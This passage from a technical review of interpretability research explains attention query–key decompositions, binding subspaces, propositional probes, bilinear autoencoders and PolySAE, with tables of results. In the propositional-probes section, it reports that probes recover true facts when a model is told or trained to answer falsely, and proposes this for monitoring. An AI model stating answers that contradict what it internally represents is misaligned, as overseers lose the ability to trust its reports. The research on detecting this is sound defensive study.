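A single head may also be the wrong thing to decompose. Bushnaq and colleagues used their parameter decomposition to split W_Q into query pieces and W_K into key pieces, and each query piece interacts with each key piece. In the layer they examined, no piece was confined to one head. One query piece and one key piece, both in use on more than 96 per cent of tokens, together directed attention to recent tokens in several heads. Removing this query piece greatly reduced that attention, while removing any other query piece made no visible difference. The same query piece and a second key piece,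 which responded to punctuation, line breaks and a few common words, directed attention to boundaries further back.

### Tracing attention in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The most detailed case studies come from Anthropic. Its researchers had been drawing attribution graphs, which diagram how features influence one another and the model's answer on a single prompt. These graphs treated attention weights as fixed, so they could show that information had moved between tokens but not why. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) filled this gap by computing every query–key term in a head's score, including the terms for biases and SAE reconstruction errors, and listing them by size. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) had already examined, in less depth, how individual SAE features produce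 attention.

Given a prompt that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with a second "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". In one set of heads, "first name" features at "Sally" interacted with "title before a name" features at the first "Aunt", which moved the information about "Aunt" to "Sally". In another set, the second "Aunt" attended to "Sally" partly because "Sally", the key token, had features for names in general and for names of aunts and uncles. When Kamath and colleagues removed the aunt-and-uncle features from the keys of the important heads, the model predicted generic aunts' names instead.

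With "Aunt Mary Sue", two pairs of features contributed separately to the attention score. "Mary" at the query token interacted with "token after Mary" at the key token, and features for an aunt's or uncle's name interacted with each other. The cross terms between the pairs were weak, so the score could not come from a single product of one query direction and one key direction.

The role of these products is clearest when the model is asked whether a banana is yellow or red. Kamath and colleagues found two groups of heads that directly checked whether the banana matched the colour in the question. They had expected the model to work out the banana's colour first and then compare the two colours. A yellow feature at the query token and a banana feature at the key token raised the scores in "concordance heads" and lowered them in "discordance heads". A red feature paired with the banana feature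 had the opposite effect. Replacing yellow with red on the query side of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also helped to check the sum 18 + 5 = 23.

This is a conjunction across two tokens, and good causal evidence supports it. The example does not test binding, because the prompt has only one object and one colour, and the correct combination is general knowledge.

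Kamath and colleagues explained other cases less completely. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the heads attended to the right option because its tokens had "correct answer" features. Moving these features to another option changed the model's choice. But they could not fully trace how the model determined which answer was correct, because SAE reconstruction errors obscured the inputs that came from other tokens. They also left open how position affects which aunt is chosen when a text mentions several.

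They caution that a head's role on one prompt may not be its only role. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool Anthropic has since built for viewing what a head does across a wide range of text.

### Where a head attends and what it moves

A complete list of feature pairs explains a token's score but not how much attention the token gets, because softmax makes that depend on the other tokens' scores. A token with a score of 11 gets 88 per cent of the attention if the only other token scores 9, but 12 per cent if the other token scores 13. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the attention, so a large term has no effect if it is the same for every token. Franco and colleagues therefore subtract the average score of the other tokens before they decompose a score. Kamath and colleagues can list the terms for every token, including negative terms, but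 have to look for important inhibition by hand.

Two matrices that are not part of the attention score, W_V and W_O, determine what the head moves. They select information from the attended token and write it to the query token. In the model that Bushnaq and colleagues studied, the heads that shared the recent-token pair seemed to read mostly different parts of the activation, so heads with similar attention patterns could move different information. Kamath and colleagues therefore calculate how much each head contributes to the link between a feature at one token and a feature at another. The contribution is proportional to the attention weight and to how strongly W_V and W_O connect the two features.

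Several heads often do the same job, which makes interventions harder to interpret. In the "Aunt Sally" example, Kamath and colleagues had to change between 3 and 10 per cent of the model's heads. They suspect that when one head stops attending, a later one compensates. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many changes to get the same effect.

### Contrastive covariance

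Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, look for feature pairs without an SAE. They choose a property and collect queries q with two sets of keys k: one set matches the query on that property and the other does not, while everything else stays the same on average. They then compute

ΔC = average of qkᵀ over matching pairs − average of qkᵀ over non-matching pairs.

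Whatever the two sets have in common cancels in ΔC. The singular vectors of ΔC give the directions that represent the property in queries and in keys, and the number of large singular values shows how many dimensions the property uses. In small trained networks, this method found the right number of dimensions when the head had room for every property, but not when it had to store them in superposition.

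Lee and colleagues applied the method to binding in Llama 3.1-8B. Each prompt listed nine objects in nine lettered boxes, followed by a question about which box held one of them, such as the jam. Nine heads attended to the correct box at least 30 per cent of the time, against 11 per cent by chance. The keys of the box tokens encoded the position of the object–box pair in the list, using two or three dimensions, and the identity of the object, usually using nine or ten.

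Swapping either kind of information between two boxes' keys moved some of the attention to the wrong box, and swapping both moved most of it. Swaps in random subspaces of the same size had almost no effect. Because the prompts contain many objects and boxes in shuffled combinations, these results are evidence about binding as well as conjunction. Lee and colleagues measured the change in attention but did not report whether the model's answer also changed.

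The two subspaces also leave part of each score unexplained. If they overlap, the method attributes the shared part to whichever subspace the researcher removes first. A larger limitation is that the researcher must know beforehand which property to contrast, so the method can find only forms of binding that the researcher already suspects.

### The binding subspace

The idea that tokens carry tags comes from Feng and Steinhardt's *How do language models bind entities in context?* They found that a name's activation is roughly the sum of a vector for the name and a binding vector, which acts as the tag. The activation for an attribute, such as a country, has the same form. The representation is therefore additive, and a product appears only when two tags are compared.

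In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) assumed that some matrix H makes bᵀHb′ large when a name with binding vector b and an attribute with binding vector b′ belong together. The expression bᵀHb′ has the same form as an attention score, but H describes the behaviour of the whole model, across all its heads and layers. The researchers estimated H from texts such as "Alice lives in Laos. Bob lives in Peru."

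1. They erased the binding by moving the two names' binding vectors to their midpoint, and did the same for the countries. Ideally, the model can then only guess who lives where.
2. They added a vector x to Alice's activation and subtracted it from Bob's, then added y to Laos and subtracted it from Peru.
3. They asked where each person lives and defined the binding strength F(x, y) as the average probability of the correct answer.

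With no changes, F should be 0.5. Separating only the names should not help, because the countries' tags remain identical, and separating only the countries fails for the same reason. F should rise only when x and y match, which for small changes means

F(x, y) ≈ 0.5 + xᵀHy.

H is therefore the matrix of mixed second derivatives of F with respect to x and y. It relates raw directions at two different tokens, unlike a Hessian between SAE latents. Its singular vectors give one binding subspace for names and another for attributes.

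In Tulu-2-13B, a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, Feng and colleagues swapped two names' activations within a subspace of 50 of the 5,120 directions, and the model's answers about where the two people lived also swapped. This worked in texts with three people, although they had computed H from texts with two. Swaps within a subspace that they had trained directly for this purpose did not work for the second and third people.

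Feng and colleagues then built propositional probes, which turn activations into statements such as LivesIn(Alice, Laos). Linear probes first identify the names, countries, foods and occupations in a text. For each attribute, the method picks the name whose activation is closest to the attribute's own within the binding subspace. Each test text gave six random facts about two people. They trained the probes only on simple template sentences, then tested them on those sentences, on English stories that GPT-3.5 wrote from the same facts, and on Spanish translations of the stories. The table compares the probes with asking the model directly. "All correct" is the share of texts with all six facts right and nothing extra. "Overlap" is the number of statements shared with the true set, divided by the number in at least one of the two sets.

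| Test | Probes: all correct | Asking: all correct | Probes: overlap | Asking: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 97% | 100% | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| English stories | 55% | 93% | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Spanish stories | 26% | 40% | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Templates, told to answer the opposite | 98% | 7% | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| English stories, told to answer the opposite | 55% | 4% | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| Spanish stories, told to answer the opposite | 24% | 6% | 0.76 | 0.51 |
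| Spanish stories, model trained to answer wrongly | 9% | 0% | 0.68 | 0.00 |

These results depend on the binding subspace. When Feng and colleagues replaced it with a random one, the overlap on the templates fell from 0.99 to 0.33, roughly what assigning attributes to people at random would give. Much of the drop in performance on the stories comes from misidentifying the words. If the four linear probes made independent errors, these errors alone would limit the all-correct rate to about 68 per cent in English and 35 per cent in Spanish.

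The last four rows suggest that the probes could be useful for monitoring, since the activations still held the facts when the model's answers were wrong. Feng and colleagues also found that gender stereotypes about occupations affected the probes, but less than they affected the answers.

The subspace captures word order as well as binding. Feng and colleagues tested texts that introduce Alice and Bob, then say where "the latter" lives before saying where "the former" does. The probes got both countries right 44 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for random pairing and zero for pairing by order. Requiring each person to have a different country raised this to 76 per cent. With three people, the similarity measure did not clearly separate the second from the third, even though the swaps had worked.

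The probes also do not decode the relation itself from the activations. They output "lives in" whenever the attribute is a country, so they would do so even if the text gave the country where Alice was born. They also could not distinguish "Alice teaches Bob" from "Bob teaches Alice", because a name can fill either role. Feng and colleagues recovered which attribute belongs to which person, and they leave role–filler binding in Smolensky's sense to future work.

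## Autoencoders that reconstruct pairwise products

Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, multiply measurements of a single token's activation, whereas attention multiplies features at two tokens, and they build the products into the dictionary. Their bilinear autoencoder reconstructs x⊗x, the table of all products of two entries of the activation x, instead of reconstructing x as an SAE does.

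The researchers who built these autoencoders were looking for curved features rather than binding. Some properties seem to occupy a curve or surface in activation space, called a manifold, instead of a single direction. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can capture a manifold. It can use a small group of latents whose directions together span the whole shape, or it can use many latents that each cover one patch. Either way, the SAE does not record which latents belong to the same shape, so a researcher has to group them afterwards.

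### One latent in two dimensions

Each latent in a bilinear autoencoder has two learned vectors, l and r, and its value is

f = (l·x)(r·x).

A hidden unit in a bilinear layer has the same formula. With l = (1, 0) and r = (0, 1), the latent is x₁x₂. The table compares this latent with an SAE latent, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.3), on activations of length one. Dooms and Gauderis rescale all their inputs to this length.

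| Activation | Bilinear latent | SAE latent |
|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.48 | 0.1 |
| (−0.6, −0.8) | 0.48 | 0 |
| (0.6, −0.8) | −0.48 | 0 |
| (0.96, 0.28) | 0.27 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |

Flipping the sign of both entries of the activation leaves the bilinear latent unchanged, and flipping only one makes it negative. The latent also has no threshold, so as the activation turns from (0.6, 0.8) towards (1, 0), it fades gradually and reaches zero only at the end, while the SAE latent reaches zero along the way. Bilinear latents can still be very selective in practice. For one that responds to possessive pronouns such as "their" and "her", 99 per cent of 128,000 sampled values were below 0.00002.

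The table of pairwise products is the same for x and −x, so the autoencoder cannot distinguish an activation from its opposite. A latent with l = r computes a square, so it cannot distinguish opposite directions. For example, the not-good and not-bad features that Pearce and colleagues found point in nearly opposite directions, and a squared latent along that line would respond to both. A latent with different l and r can distinguish opposite directions if r·x is positive on nearly every token, because its sign then follows the sign of l·x.

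### A loss that never builds the table

Dooms and Gauderis worked mainly with Qwen3-0.6B, a small open language model from Alibaba. Its activations have 1,024 entries, so each product table has 1,048,576. Building a table for every token would make training very slow, so they rearranged the loss to avoid doing so.

Write the table as one long vector X, and let B be the matrix whose rows are the vectors l⊗r, one for each latent. The latents are then f = BX. The decoder uses the same matrix turned on its side, so the reconstruction is X̂ = Bᵀf. The squared error has three parts:

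‖X̂ − X‖² = X̂·X̂ − 2X̂·X + X·X

- X̂·X̂ equals fᵀ(BBᵀ)f, because X̂ = Bᵀf.
- X̂·X equals fᵀBX, which is fᵀf.
- X·X is the fourth power of the length of x, which is 1.

The loss is therefore

fᵀ(BBᵀ)f − 2fᵀf + 1.

The formula no longer contains the table. It uses B only through BBᵀ, whose entry for latents i and j is (lᵢ·lⱼ)(rᵢ·rⱼ), so the full B isn't needed either. For the latent x₁x₂ and the activation (0.6, 0.8), the formula gives an error of 0.48² − 2 × 0.48² + 1 = 0.7696. Building the table gives the same error. The latent reproduces one of the table's two 0.48 entries and misses the other three entries, so the error is 0.36² + 0.48² + 0.64² = 0.7696.

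With 16,384 latents, B would have about 17 billion entries, while the vectors l and r together have about 34 million. BBᵀ has about 268 million entries, but the computer can process it in blocks without storing the whole matrix. Computing time still grows with the square of the number of latents. The basic version took about ten minutes to train on one consumer graphics card.

Reconstructing products also changes the role of sparsity. Without a sparsity penalty, an SAE with more latents than activation entries could copy its input, but a bilinear autoencoder with 16,384 latents has too few to copy all 524,800 distinct products. However, the reconstructed table generally doesn't match the products of any activation, so a researcher can't put it back into the model and measure how well the model still predicts text, which is a standard test of an SAE.

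### Sparsity, ordering and mixing

Dooms and Gauderis add three optional extensions. To make latents selective, they penalise the Hoyer density, which measures how evenly a latent's activity spreads over the n tokens in a training batch. If f now holds one latent's values on those tokens,

density = (‖f‖₁/‖f‖₂ − 1)/(√n − 1),

where ‖f‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values and ‖f‖₂ is the vector's length. On four tokens, the values (5, 0, 0, 0) have a density of 0, (3, 4, 0, 0) a density of 0.4 and (1, 1, 1, 1) a density of 1. Doubling every value leaves the density unchanged. The usual SAE penalty would double, which gives training a reason to shrink latents and can leave some of them permanently inactive.

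The ordering extension ranks latents by importance. Training minimizes the summed error of many partial reconstructions, the first using only latent 1, the next using latents 1 and 2, and so on, so the early latents must reduce the error as much as possible. The shortcut still works, with each entry of BBᵀ weighted according to how many partial reconstructions include both latents. An ordered autoencoder reached a low error with fewer latents than an ordinary one whose latents Dooms and Gauderis had ranked after training, but it reconstructed less well when all latents were used.

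The mixing extension uses a matrix D to compress the 16,384 latents into 2,048 weighted sums before decoding. This pushes the autoencoder to combine latents that vary together. Mixing reduced the error in all but the model's first few layers.

A weighted sum of latents is as easy to analyse as a single one, because it is also a quadratic form:

Σⱼ cⱼ(lⱼ·x)(rⱼ·x) = xᵀ(Σⱼ cⱼlⱼrⱼᵀ)x

The matrix in the brackets is an interaction matrix, so its eigenvectors give the directions the combination responds to. SAE latents do not combine this way, since adding two ReLU units does not generally give another ReLU unit. Combinations can also follow curved shapes. For example, x₁² + x₂² is constant on any circle centered at the origin.

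### Results on Qwen3-0.6B

At layer 18, the density penalty reduced the latents' density from 0.6 to 0.2 without increasing reconstruction error. Stronger penalties raised the error. A latent that was equally active on 36 per cent of a large batch and zero elsewhere would have a density of about 0.6, and one active on 4 per cent, about 0.2. Around 2 per cent of latents stayed dense even under the strongest penalty.

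The reconstructions are harder to compare with an SAE's. A small squared error in x becomes about twice as large in x⊗x. After correcting for this, the bilinear autoencoders reconstructed x⊗x better than a Top-k SAE in most layers. But the SAE used only 50 latents per token, while bilinear latents are rarely exactly zero. When Dooms and Gauderis kept only the largest bilinear latents, they needed more than 500 per token for a competitive reconstruction. The lower error therefore doesn't show that the bilinear dictionary gives a shorter description of an activation.

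Two autoencoders that differed only in their random starting point learned complete maps from X to X̂ that were more than 99 per cent similar. Individual latents were less consistent. Between autoencoders with different sparsity penalties, the best one-to-one matching of latents scored between 0.5 and 0.6. However, even an autoencoder compared with itself scored only 0.65 to 0.8 on this measure, because its latents overlap.

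Different sets of latents can produce the same reconstruction. For example, Alice × Paris and Alice × London reconstruct the table exactly as well as Alice × (Paris + London) and Alice × (Paris − London), once the second pair is divided by √2. Both pairs have the same reconstruction error, so only the sparsity penalty can make one preferable to the other.

### How the curved features were found

Dooms and Gauderis trained an autoencoder with mixing to look for manifolds. The matrix DᵀD shows which latents the autoencoder combines, and they searched the matrix's rows for latents with several strong partners of similar size. They merged the ten strongest entries in a row into one combination and took its three most important eigenvectors. They then projected activations onto these directions, using the 64,000 of 256,000 that most strongly activated the group.

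Dooms and Gauderis spent about an hour inspecting about 50 candidates and displayed the most interesting ones. Two of the four chosen examples are curved or bent: the first digits of years form a ring, and different senses of "new" form a triangle. The other two, for verb negation and for conjunctions that introduce a subordinate clause, look like ordinary linear features. Most of the concepts they saw were linear, but roughly half of the candidates showed some additional nonlinear structure.

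That proportion was judged by eye from candidates that an algorithm had already selected for interacting latents, so it does not estimate how common manifolds are in the model. Dooms and Gauderis also show the first four latents without selection, which are plainer. One responds to conditional clauses, especially "if". Another combines words like "global" and "international" with words like "believe" and "feel", probably because the two groups happen to share a subspace. Leaving out weakly activating tokens can also create gaps in a picture that are not in the data. The weights alone determine the three directions, but a researcher needs the model's activations to see whether they form a ring or a cloud along those directions.

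### The 2026 version

In *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2026) moved the grouping into training. They compared three kinds of latent on Qwen3.5-0.8B. An atomic latent is a single product. A composite latent is a weighted sum of products from a shared pool, about 16 on average. A quadratic latent can use the whole pool. In every layer tested, quadratic latents had the lowest error and atomic latents the highest. Five dimensions captured most composite latents well, but quadratic latents spread over many more, so keeping latents simple required a constraint during training.

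An online viewer shows all 8,192 composite latents from layer 18. One latent groups "drug" with words for common addictions such as coffee, smoking and alcohol. Another is positive or negative on "in" depending on whether a time or a place follows. About 10 per cent of the latents are dense. The paper's main examples are hand-picked, but it also shows six chosen at random, except that two dense latents were left out. Some of the six are mostly linear, and the others consist of clusters.

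Individual latents were again unstable. They agreed by only 15 to 50 per cent between autoencoders with different sparsity penalties, although whole autoencoders agreed by more than 90 per cent when their sparsity was similar. Dooms and colleagues conclude that finding an interpretable decomposition may matter more than finding the true one. They left causal tests to future work, so it is not yet known whether the model uses any of these shapes.

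They prove that a squared latent exceeds a threshold on exponentially fewer random inputs than a linear one, but they apply the same threshold to both latents. A square above 0.5 requires a projection of more than 0.71 in absolute value, while the linear latent only has to exceed 0.5. With the same cut-off on the projection, the squared latent responds to twice as many inputs, because it responds to both positive and negative projections.

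They also describe the sum of two squares, (w₁·x)² + (w₂·x)², as a conjunction detector, but if two features lie along perpendicular directions w₁ and w₂, each adds the same amount whether or not the other is present, so they have no joint effect without a threshold on the total. A difference of squares can express a real conjunction, such as x₁x₂ = ¼[(x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)²].

### Curved features are not bound pairs

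An autoencoder can find manifolds without reconstructing products. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) group the directions of an otherwise ordinary dictionary into small blocks and keep only the most active blocks for each input, while the decoder still adds vectors. On artificial data with known shapes, single blocks recovered 93 to 97 per cent of the variance of each shape, compared with about 53 per cent for a Top-k SAE. In image models, they found a continuous set of curve orientations and others for lighting and shadows. A curved feature is therefore compatible with an additive representation, and the products in a bilinear autoencoder come from the analysis tool.

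None of the shapes found so far has the structure of roles and fillers. A position on the ring of years shows which digits a token contains, but not what happened in that year or to whom. The latents do not supply roles either, since l and r are as interchangeable as the two factors in a bilinear layer. If the activation records which person is paired with which city, a latent could learn to respond to that pairing, but neither bilinear autoencoder paper tests this with texts in which two people swap cities.

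Multiplying each token's vector by itself before summing over tokens can preserve some pairings between features. In Goodfire's *Covariance-based Sequence Pooling*, Dooms, Wang and Pearce (2026) summarise a long DNA sequence by averaging x⊗x over its tokens, where x is a token's vector, instead of averaging x as usual. Their motivating case is a protein that binds to an RNA molecule only if a certain motif lies inside a loop. The average of x can be the same whether the motif is inside the loop or elsewhere, but the average of x⊗x differs. Similarly, if one token contains Alice and Paris and another contains Bob and London, the people-by-cities block of the summed products pairs Alice with Paris and Bob with London.

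With a learned compression of the table, this method predicted 39 measures of genome activity better than ordinary averaging did, raising R², the share of variance explained, by 52.9 per cent. For 763 labels of gene function, it raised a different measure, AUC, by 8.4 per cent. These gains may not come entirely from pairing features, because the table also records how strongly each feature varies. Goodfire describes the experiments as small-scale checks, and they did not include language.

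"Alice" and "Paris" are usually separate tokens, so their features may never appear in the same activation. If each token's activation also includes a binding vector, as Feng and Steinhardt found, the averaged table would contain the outer product of Alice's features with her binding vector and the outer product of Paris's features with a matching one. This is a tensor product representation with the binding vectors as roles, but reading it would still require knowing which binding vectors match.

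## Sparse autoencoders with product terms in the decoder

PolySAE, from Koromilas and colleagues, multiplies the latents of an ordinary SAE, whereas a bilinear autoencoder multiplies raw measurements of an activation. For example, the product of the latents for "star" and "coffee" can add a direction for Starbucks.

### How the decoder works

PolySAE's encoder is the standard one: a linear map, ReLU and a rule that keeps only the largest latents. The decoder adds one vector for each active latent, as usual, and further vectors for pairs and triples of active latents:

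x̂ = c + Σᵢ zᵢdᵢ + λ₂ Σᵢⱼ zᵢzⱼbᵢⱼ + λ₃ Σᵢⱼₖ zᵢzⱼzₖgᵢⱼₖ

The vector dᵢ is the direction of latent i, bᵢⱼ is the vector for the pair of latents i and j, and gᵢⱼₖ is the vector for the triple i, j and k. PolySAE also learns the numbers λ₂ and λ₃. If both are zero, it is an ordinary SAE.

Nobody could store all these vectors. GPT-2 small has activations of 768 entries, and Koromilas and colleagues gave its dictionary 16,384 latents. The pair vectors alone would hold about 206 billion numbers, and the triple vectors about 3.4 quadrillion. PolySAE therefore uses a matrix U to compute 768 weighted sums of the latents, p₁ to p₇₆₈, and builds everything from those:

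x̂ = c + Σᵣ pᵣsᵣ + λ₂ Σᵣ pᵣ²tᵣ + λ₃ Σᵣ pᵣ³wᵣ

The vectors sᵣ, tᵣ and wᵣ are learned. The linear part uses all 768 sums, while the squares and cubes use only the first 64. After every training step, the algorithm adjusts U so that its columns are perpendicular and have length one, which stops different sums from duplicating one another.

Two active latents are enough to show how squaring a sum produces a product. Suppose an activation has entries for "famous", "beverage" and "brand". The star latent adds (1, 0, 0) and the coffee latent adds (0, 1, 0). One weighted sum is p = 0.6 × star + 0.8 × coffee, and its square goes into the brand entry. With λ₂ = 1 and no cubes, the decoder gives:

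| Star | Coffee | p | p² | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.36 | (1, 0, 0.36) |
| 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.64 | (0, 1, 0.64) |
| 1 | 1 | 1.4 | 1.96 | (1, 1, 1.96) |

When both latents are active, the brand entry is 0.96 higher than the sum of their separate effects. This increase comes from the product term, 2 × 0.6 × 0.8 × star × coffee. But star alone adds 0.36 to the brand entry, because squaring the sum also squares each latent. The "pairwise" part of PolySAE therefore also makes each latent's own contribution nonlinear, so doubling a latent more than doubles some of its effect. Similarly, the cube of p contains terms such as star² × coffee, so the "triple" part has an effect even when only two latents are active. The experiments do not separate these effects from true products of different latents.

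To get the product without the squares, the decoder needs two weighted sums, just as a conjunction in a bilinear layer needs two eigenvectors.

### A small cost and a tight restriction

On GPT-2 small, a standard SAE of this size has about 25.2 million parameters, and PolySAE adds 688,130, or 2.7 per cent. Most of the increase comes from writing the linear part as two matrices. The output vectors for the squares and cubes account for 98,304 of the added parameters. Training PolySAE took 108 minutes instead of 90 and used 10 per cent more GPU memory.

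The saving comes from making all pairs share 64 weighted sums. Every pair vector is a mixture of the same 64 output vectors, so together the pair vectors span at most 64 of the 768 dimensions. An isolated product uses two of the sums, so at most 32 separate pairs of latents could have a product term without affecting other pairs. Koromilas and colleagues count 292,361 pairs with non-negligible weights. These pairs can't represent 292,361 independently learned facts about language, because changing the weight on one pair generally changes the weights on many others.

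Koromilas and colleagues found that reconstruction did not improve when they used more than 64 sums for the squares and cubes. They conclude that interactions between features have few dimensions, but the same result would appear if the product terms contributed little to reconstruction.

### Better probes but no lower error

The main experiments compared PolySAE with ordinary SAEs on four language models: GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma-2-2B. All the dictionaries had 16,384 latents, with 64 active per token. Koromilas and colleagues tried three rules for choosing the active latents: Top-k, BatchTopK (which keeps the largest activations across a whole batch) and Matryoshka (which trains nested dictionaries of increasing size).

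They then tested how well single latents could classify text by properties such as its language, its topic or the occupation of the person it describes. For each property, they picked the latent whose average value differed most between the two classes and trained a simple classifier on it. The score is F1, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases found. They also reported how much the average score rose when the classifier could use five latents. The last two columns show these results.

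| Model and rule | SAE, 1 latent | PolySAE, 1 latent | SAE, 5 latents | PolySAE, 5 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, Top-k | 67.1 | 77.9 | 82.3 | 84.7 |
| GPT-2 small, BatchTopK | 65.7 | 78.0 | 79.3 | 84.5 |
| GPT-2 small, Matryoshka | 65.7 | 77.7 | 79.9 | 84.5 |
| Pythia-410M, Top-k | 71.2 | 77.0 | 81.4 | 86.8 |
| Pythia-410M, BatchTopK | 65.0 | 77.3 | 77.1 | 88.5 |
| Pythia-410M, Matryoshka | 64.2 | 74.6 | 74.9 | 85.0 |
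| Pythia-1.4B, Top-k | 75.9 | 81.9 | 86.1 | 88.5 |
| Pythia-1.4B, BatchTopK | 64.6 | 76.4 | 74.3 | 87.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B, Matryoshka | 64.4 | 72.1 | 75.5 | 86.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B, Top-k | 67.7 | 68.4 | 84.6 | 77.6 |
| Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK | 64.8 | 69.4 | 77.4 | 82.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka | 60.9 | 65.6 | 72.1 | 75.3 |

With one latent, PolySAE leads in all twelve settings, by about 8 points on average. With five, its average lead is 5.5 points overall and less than 1 point with the Top-k rule. PolySAE gains less from the extra latents, which Koromilas and colleagues interpret as a sign that it concentrates a property in fewer latents. But on Gemma with Top-k, the ordinary SAE leads by 7 points when five latents are used, so PolySAE's other latents seem to carry less information about the properties in that setting.

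The results are weakest on Gemma, the largest of the four models. Much of PolySAE's lead there comes from one task, identifying the language of European Parliament text. Without that task, the one-latent scores with BatchTopK are 64.1 for the SAE and 64.7 for PolySAE, and with Top-k the SAE is slightly ahead. The choice between Top-k, BatchTopK and Matryoshka also matters about as much as the product terms. On Pythia-1.4B, an ordinary Top-k SAE scores 75.9, almost the same as PolySAE with BatchTopK and better than PolySAE with Matryoshka.

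PolySAE did not improve reconstruction. Its squared error was higher than the SAE's in seven settings, lower in three and the same in two. The differences were small, and the models predicted text about equally well from either reconstruction. This counts somewhat against the idea that sums miss important structure. PolySAE's decoder can do everything an ordinary decoder can and can also multiply latents, so if products of latents explained much of what an SAE leaves out, the error should have fallen.

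The classifiers also read only the latents, never the product terms, so the improvement must come from the encoder learning different latents. Koromilas and colleagues suggest that the product terms absorb variation due to context, which leaves each latent with a cleaner meaning. They may be right, but other changes to the decoder might also explain the gain. In an ablation on GPT-2 small, a polynomial decoder without the low-rank restriction scored 76.0. Restricting the ranks lowered this to 75.0. Making the columns of U perpendicular, a constraint unrelated to multiplication, then raised it by 2.9 points to 77.9. The experiments lack a control decoder with the same factorised linear part and both λ₂ and λ₃ fixed at zero.

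Koromilas and colleagues report larger gains, typically two- to tenfold, in the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far a latent's values on one class of texts would have to shift to match its values on the other. Doubling every value of a latent doubles this distance without making the classes any easier to tell apart, so the gains may not mean that the representations are better separated, although Koromilas and colleagues interpret them that way. In their results on Amazon reviews with Gemma and BatchTopK, the distance rose from 2.8 to 10.2 thousandths while F1 for detecting sentiment fell from 71.1 to 56.4.

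### Do the pair weights mean anything?

A pair term could simply record that two features often appear together. To test this, Koromilas and colleagues calculated the strength of each pair from the decoder's weights, roughly the length of λ₂bᵢⱼ, and counted how often the two latents were active on the same token in a million web texts. The correlation between strength and count was only 0.06. For the ordinary SAE, which has no pair weights, they used the covariance of the two latents,

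average of zᵢzⱼ − (average of zᵢ)(average of zⱼ),

and found a correlation of 0.82 with the count.

The second number is high almost by construction. Suppose two latents take only the values 0 and 1, each is active on 1 per cent of tokens, and both are active on 0.5 per cent. Their covariance is 0.005 − 0.0001 = 0.0049, nearly the same as the rate at which they co-occur. The comparison is between a property of PolySAE's weights and a property of the SAE's data, so it does not show that the two kinds of decoder treat frequency differently.

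The low correlation for PolySAE shows that the weights don't only copy frequencies. But it is weak evidence that they are meaningful, since random weights would also have a correlation near zero. Koromilas and colleagues emphasize strong pairs that rarely occur together. Training provided the least direct evidence about these pairs, because the product is zero whenever either latent is off, so their weights may be mostly a side effect of the 64 shared sums.

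The examples are more persuasive. In a sentence about Starbucks, PolySAE activates a latent for "star" and another for "coffee" and "tea", while the ordinary SAE has a latent for companies such as Apple and Google. PolySAE also combines latents for "genetic" and "mod" in "genetically-modified", and it combines a latent for diet and fitness with one for "train" and "rail" in a sentence about weight training. One triple combines latents for "-ing", "stock" and "invest" in "Investing.com". These decompositions are sensible, but Koromilas and colleagues chose them from among the strongest pairs.

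To estimate how common such cases are, Koromilas and colleagues took the 10,000 most active latents, which form about 50 million pairs. They used GPT-4o-mini, a language model from OpenAI, to evaluate 70,000 of the 292,361 pairs with non-negligible weights. For each pair, they gave the model the tokens that most activate each latent and some passages in which both latents were active. The model scored from 0 to 1 how strongly each passage matched the composite concept that the two latents imply. About 12 per cent of the evaluated pairs (8,550) scored above 0.9. The researchers conclude that PolySAE adds at least that many compositional concepts to its linear dictionary.

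The judge never saw the pair vectors or their effect on the reconstruction. A passage in which the "surgery" and "transgender" latents are both active is probably about gender reassignment surgery even if the decoder gives the pair no weight. The test needs a comparison group, such as pairs with weights near zero that occur together just as often. Without one, we can't tell how many of the 8,550 depend at all on the product terms.

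Ordinary tests of single latents are stricter in one respect. In *SAEBench* (2025), a standard set of SAE tests, the judge receives an explanation of a latent and 14 passages, ten of them random, and must predict which passages activate the latent. Even these scores can be misleading. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that SAEs could score about as well on a network with random weights as on a trained one. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) found that a simple rule that exploits the structure of the test data was 96.9% accurate, while language-model judges were 83.8% accurate.

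### Steering with a sum

Koromilas and colleagues also tried to change a model's output using what PolySAE had learned. They took 27 composite concepts from their examples, such as Canada × oil for the Keystone pipeline, and wrote 12 neutral prompts for each. As GPT-2 small generated text, they added a multiple of dᵢ + dⱼ, the sum of the two latents' ordinary directions, to its layer-8 activations. They measured the target word's rank among the model's next-token predictions.

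With PolySAE's directions, the target moved up the ranking in 230 of the 324 cases and down in three. PolySAE did better than the ordinary SAE on 21 of the 27 concepts, by an average of 41.5 places. Koromilas and colleagues also computed a reference direction for each concept by subtracting the average activation on 20 sentences without the concept from the average on 20 sentences with it. PolySAE's summed directions were slightly closer to this reference than the SAE's, with a cosine similarity of 0.37 compared with 0.31.

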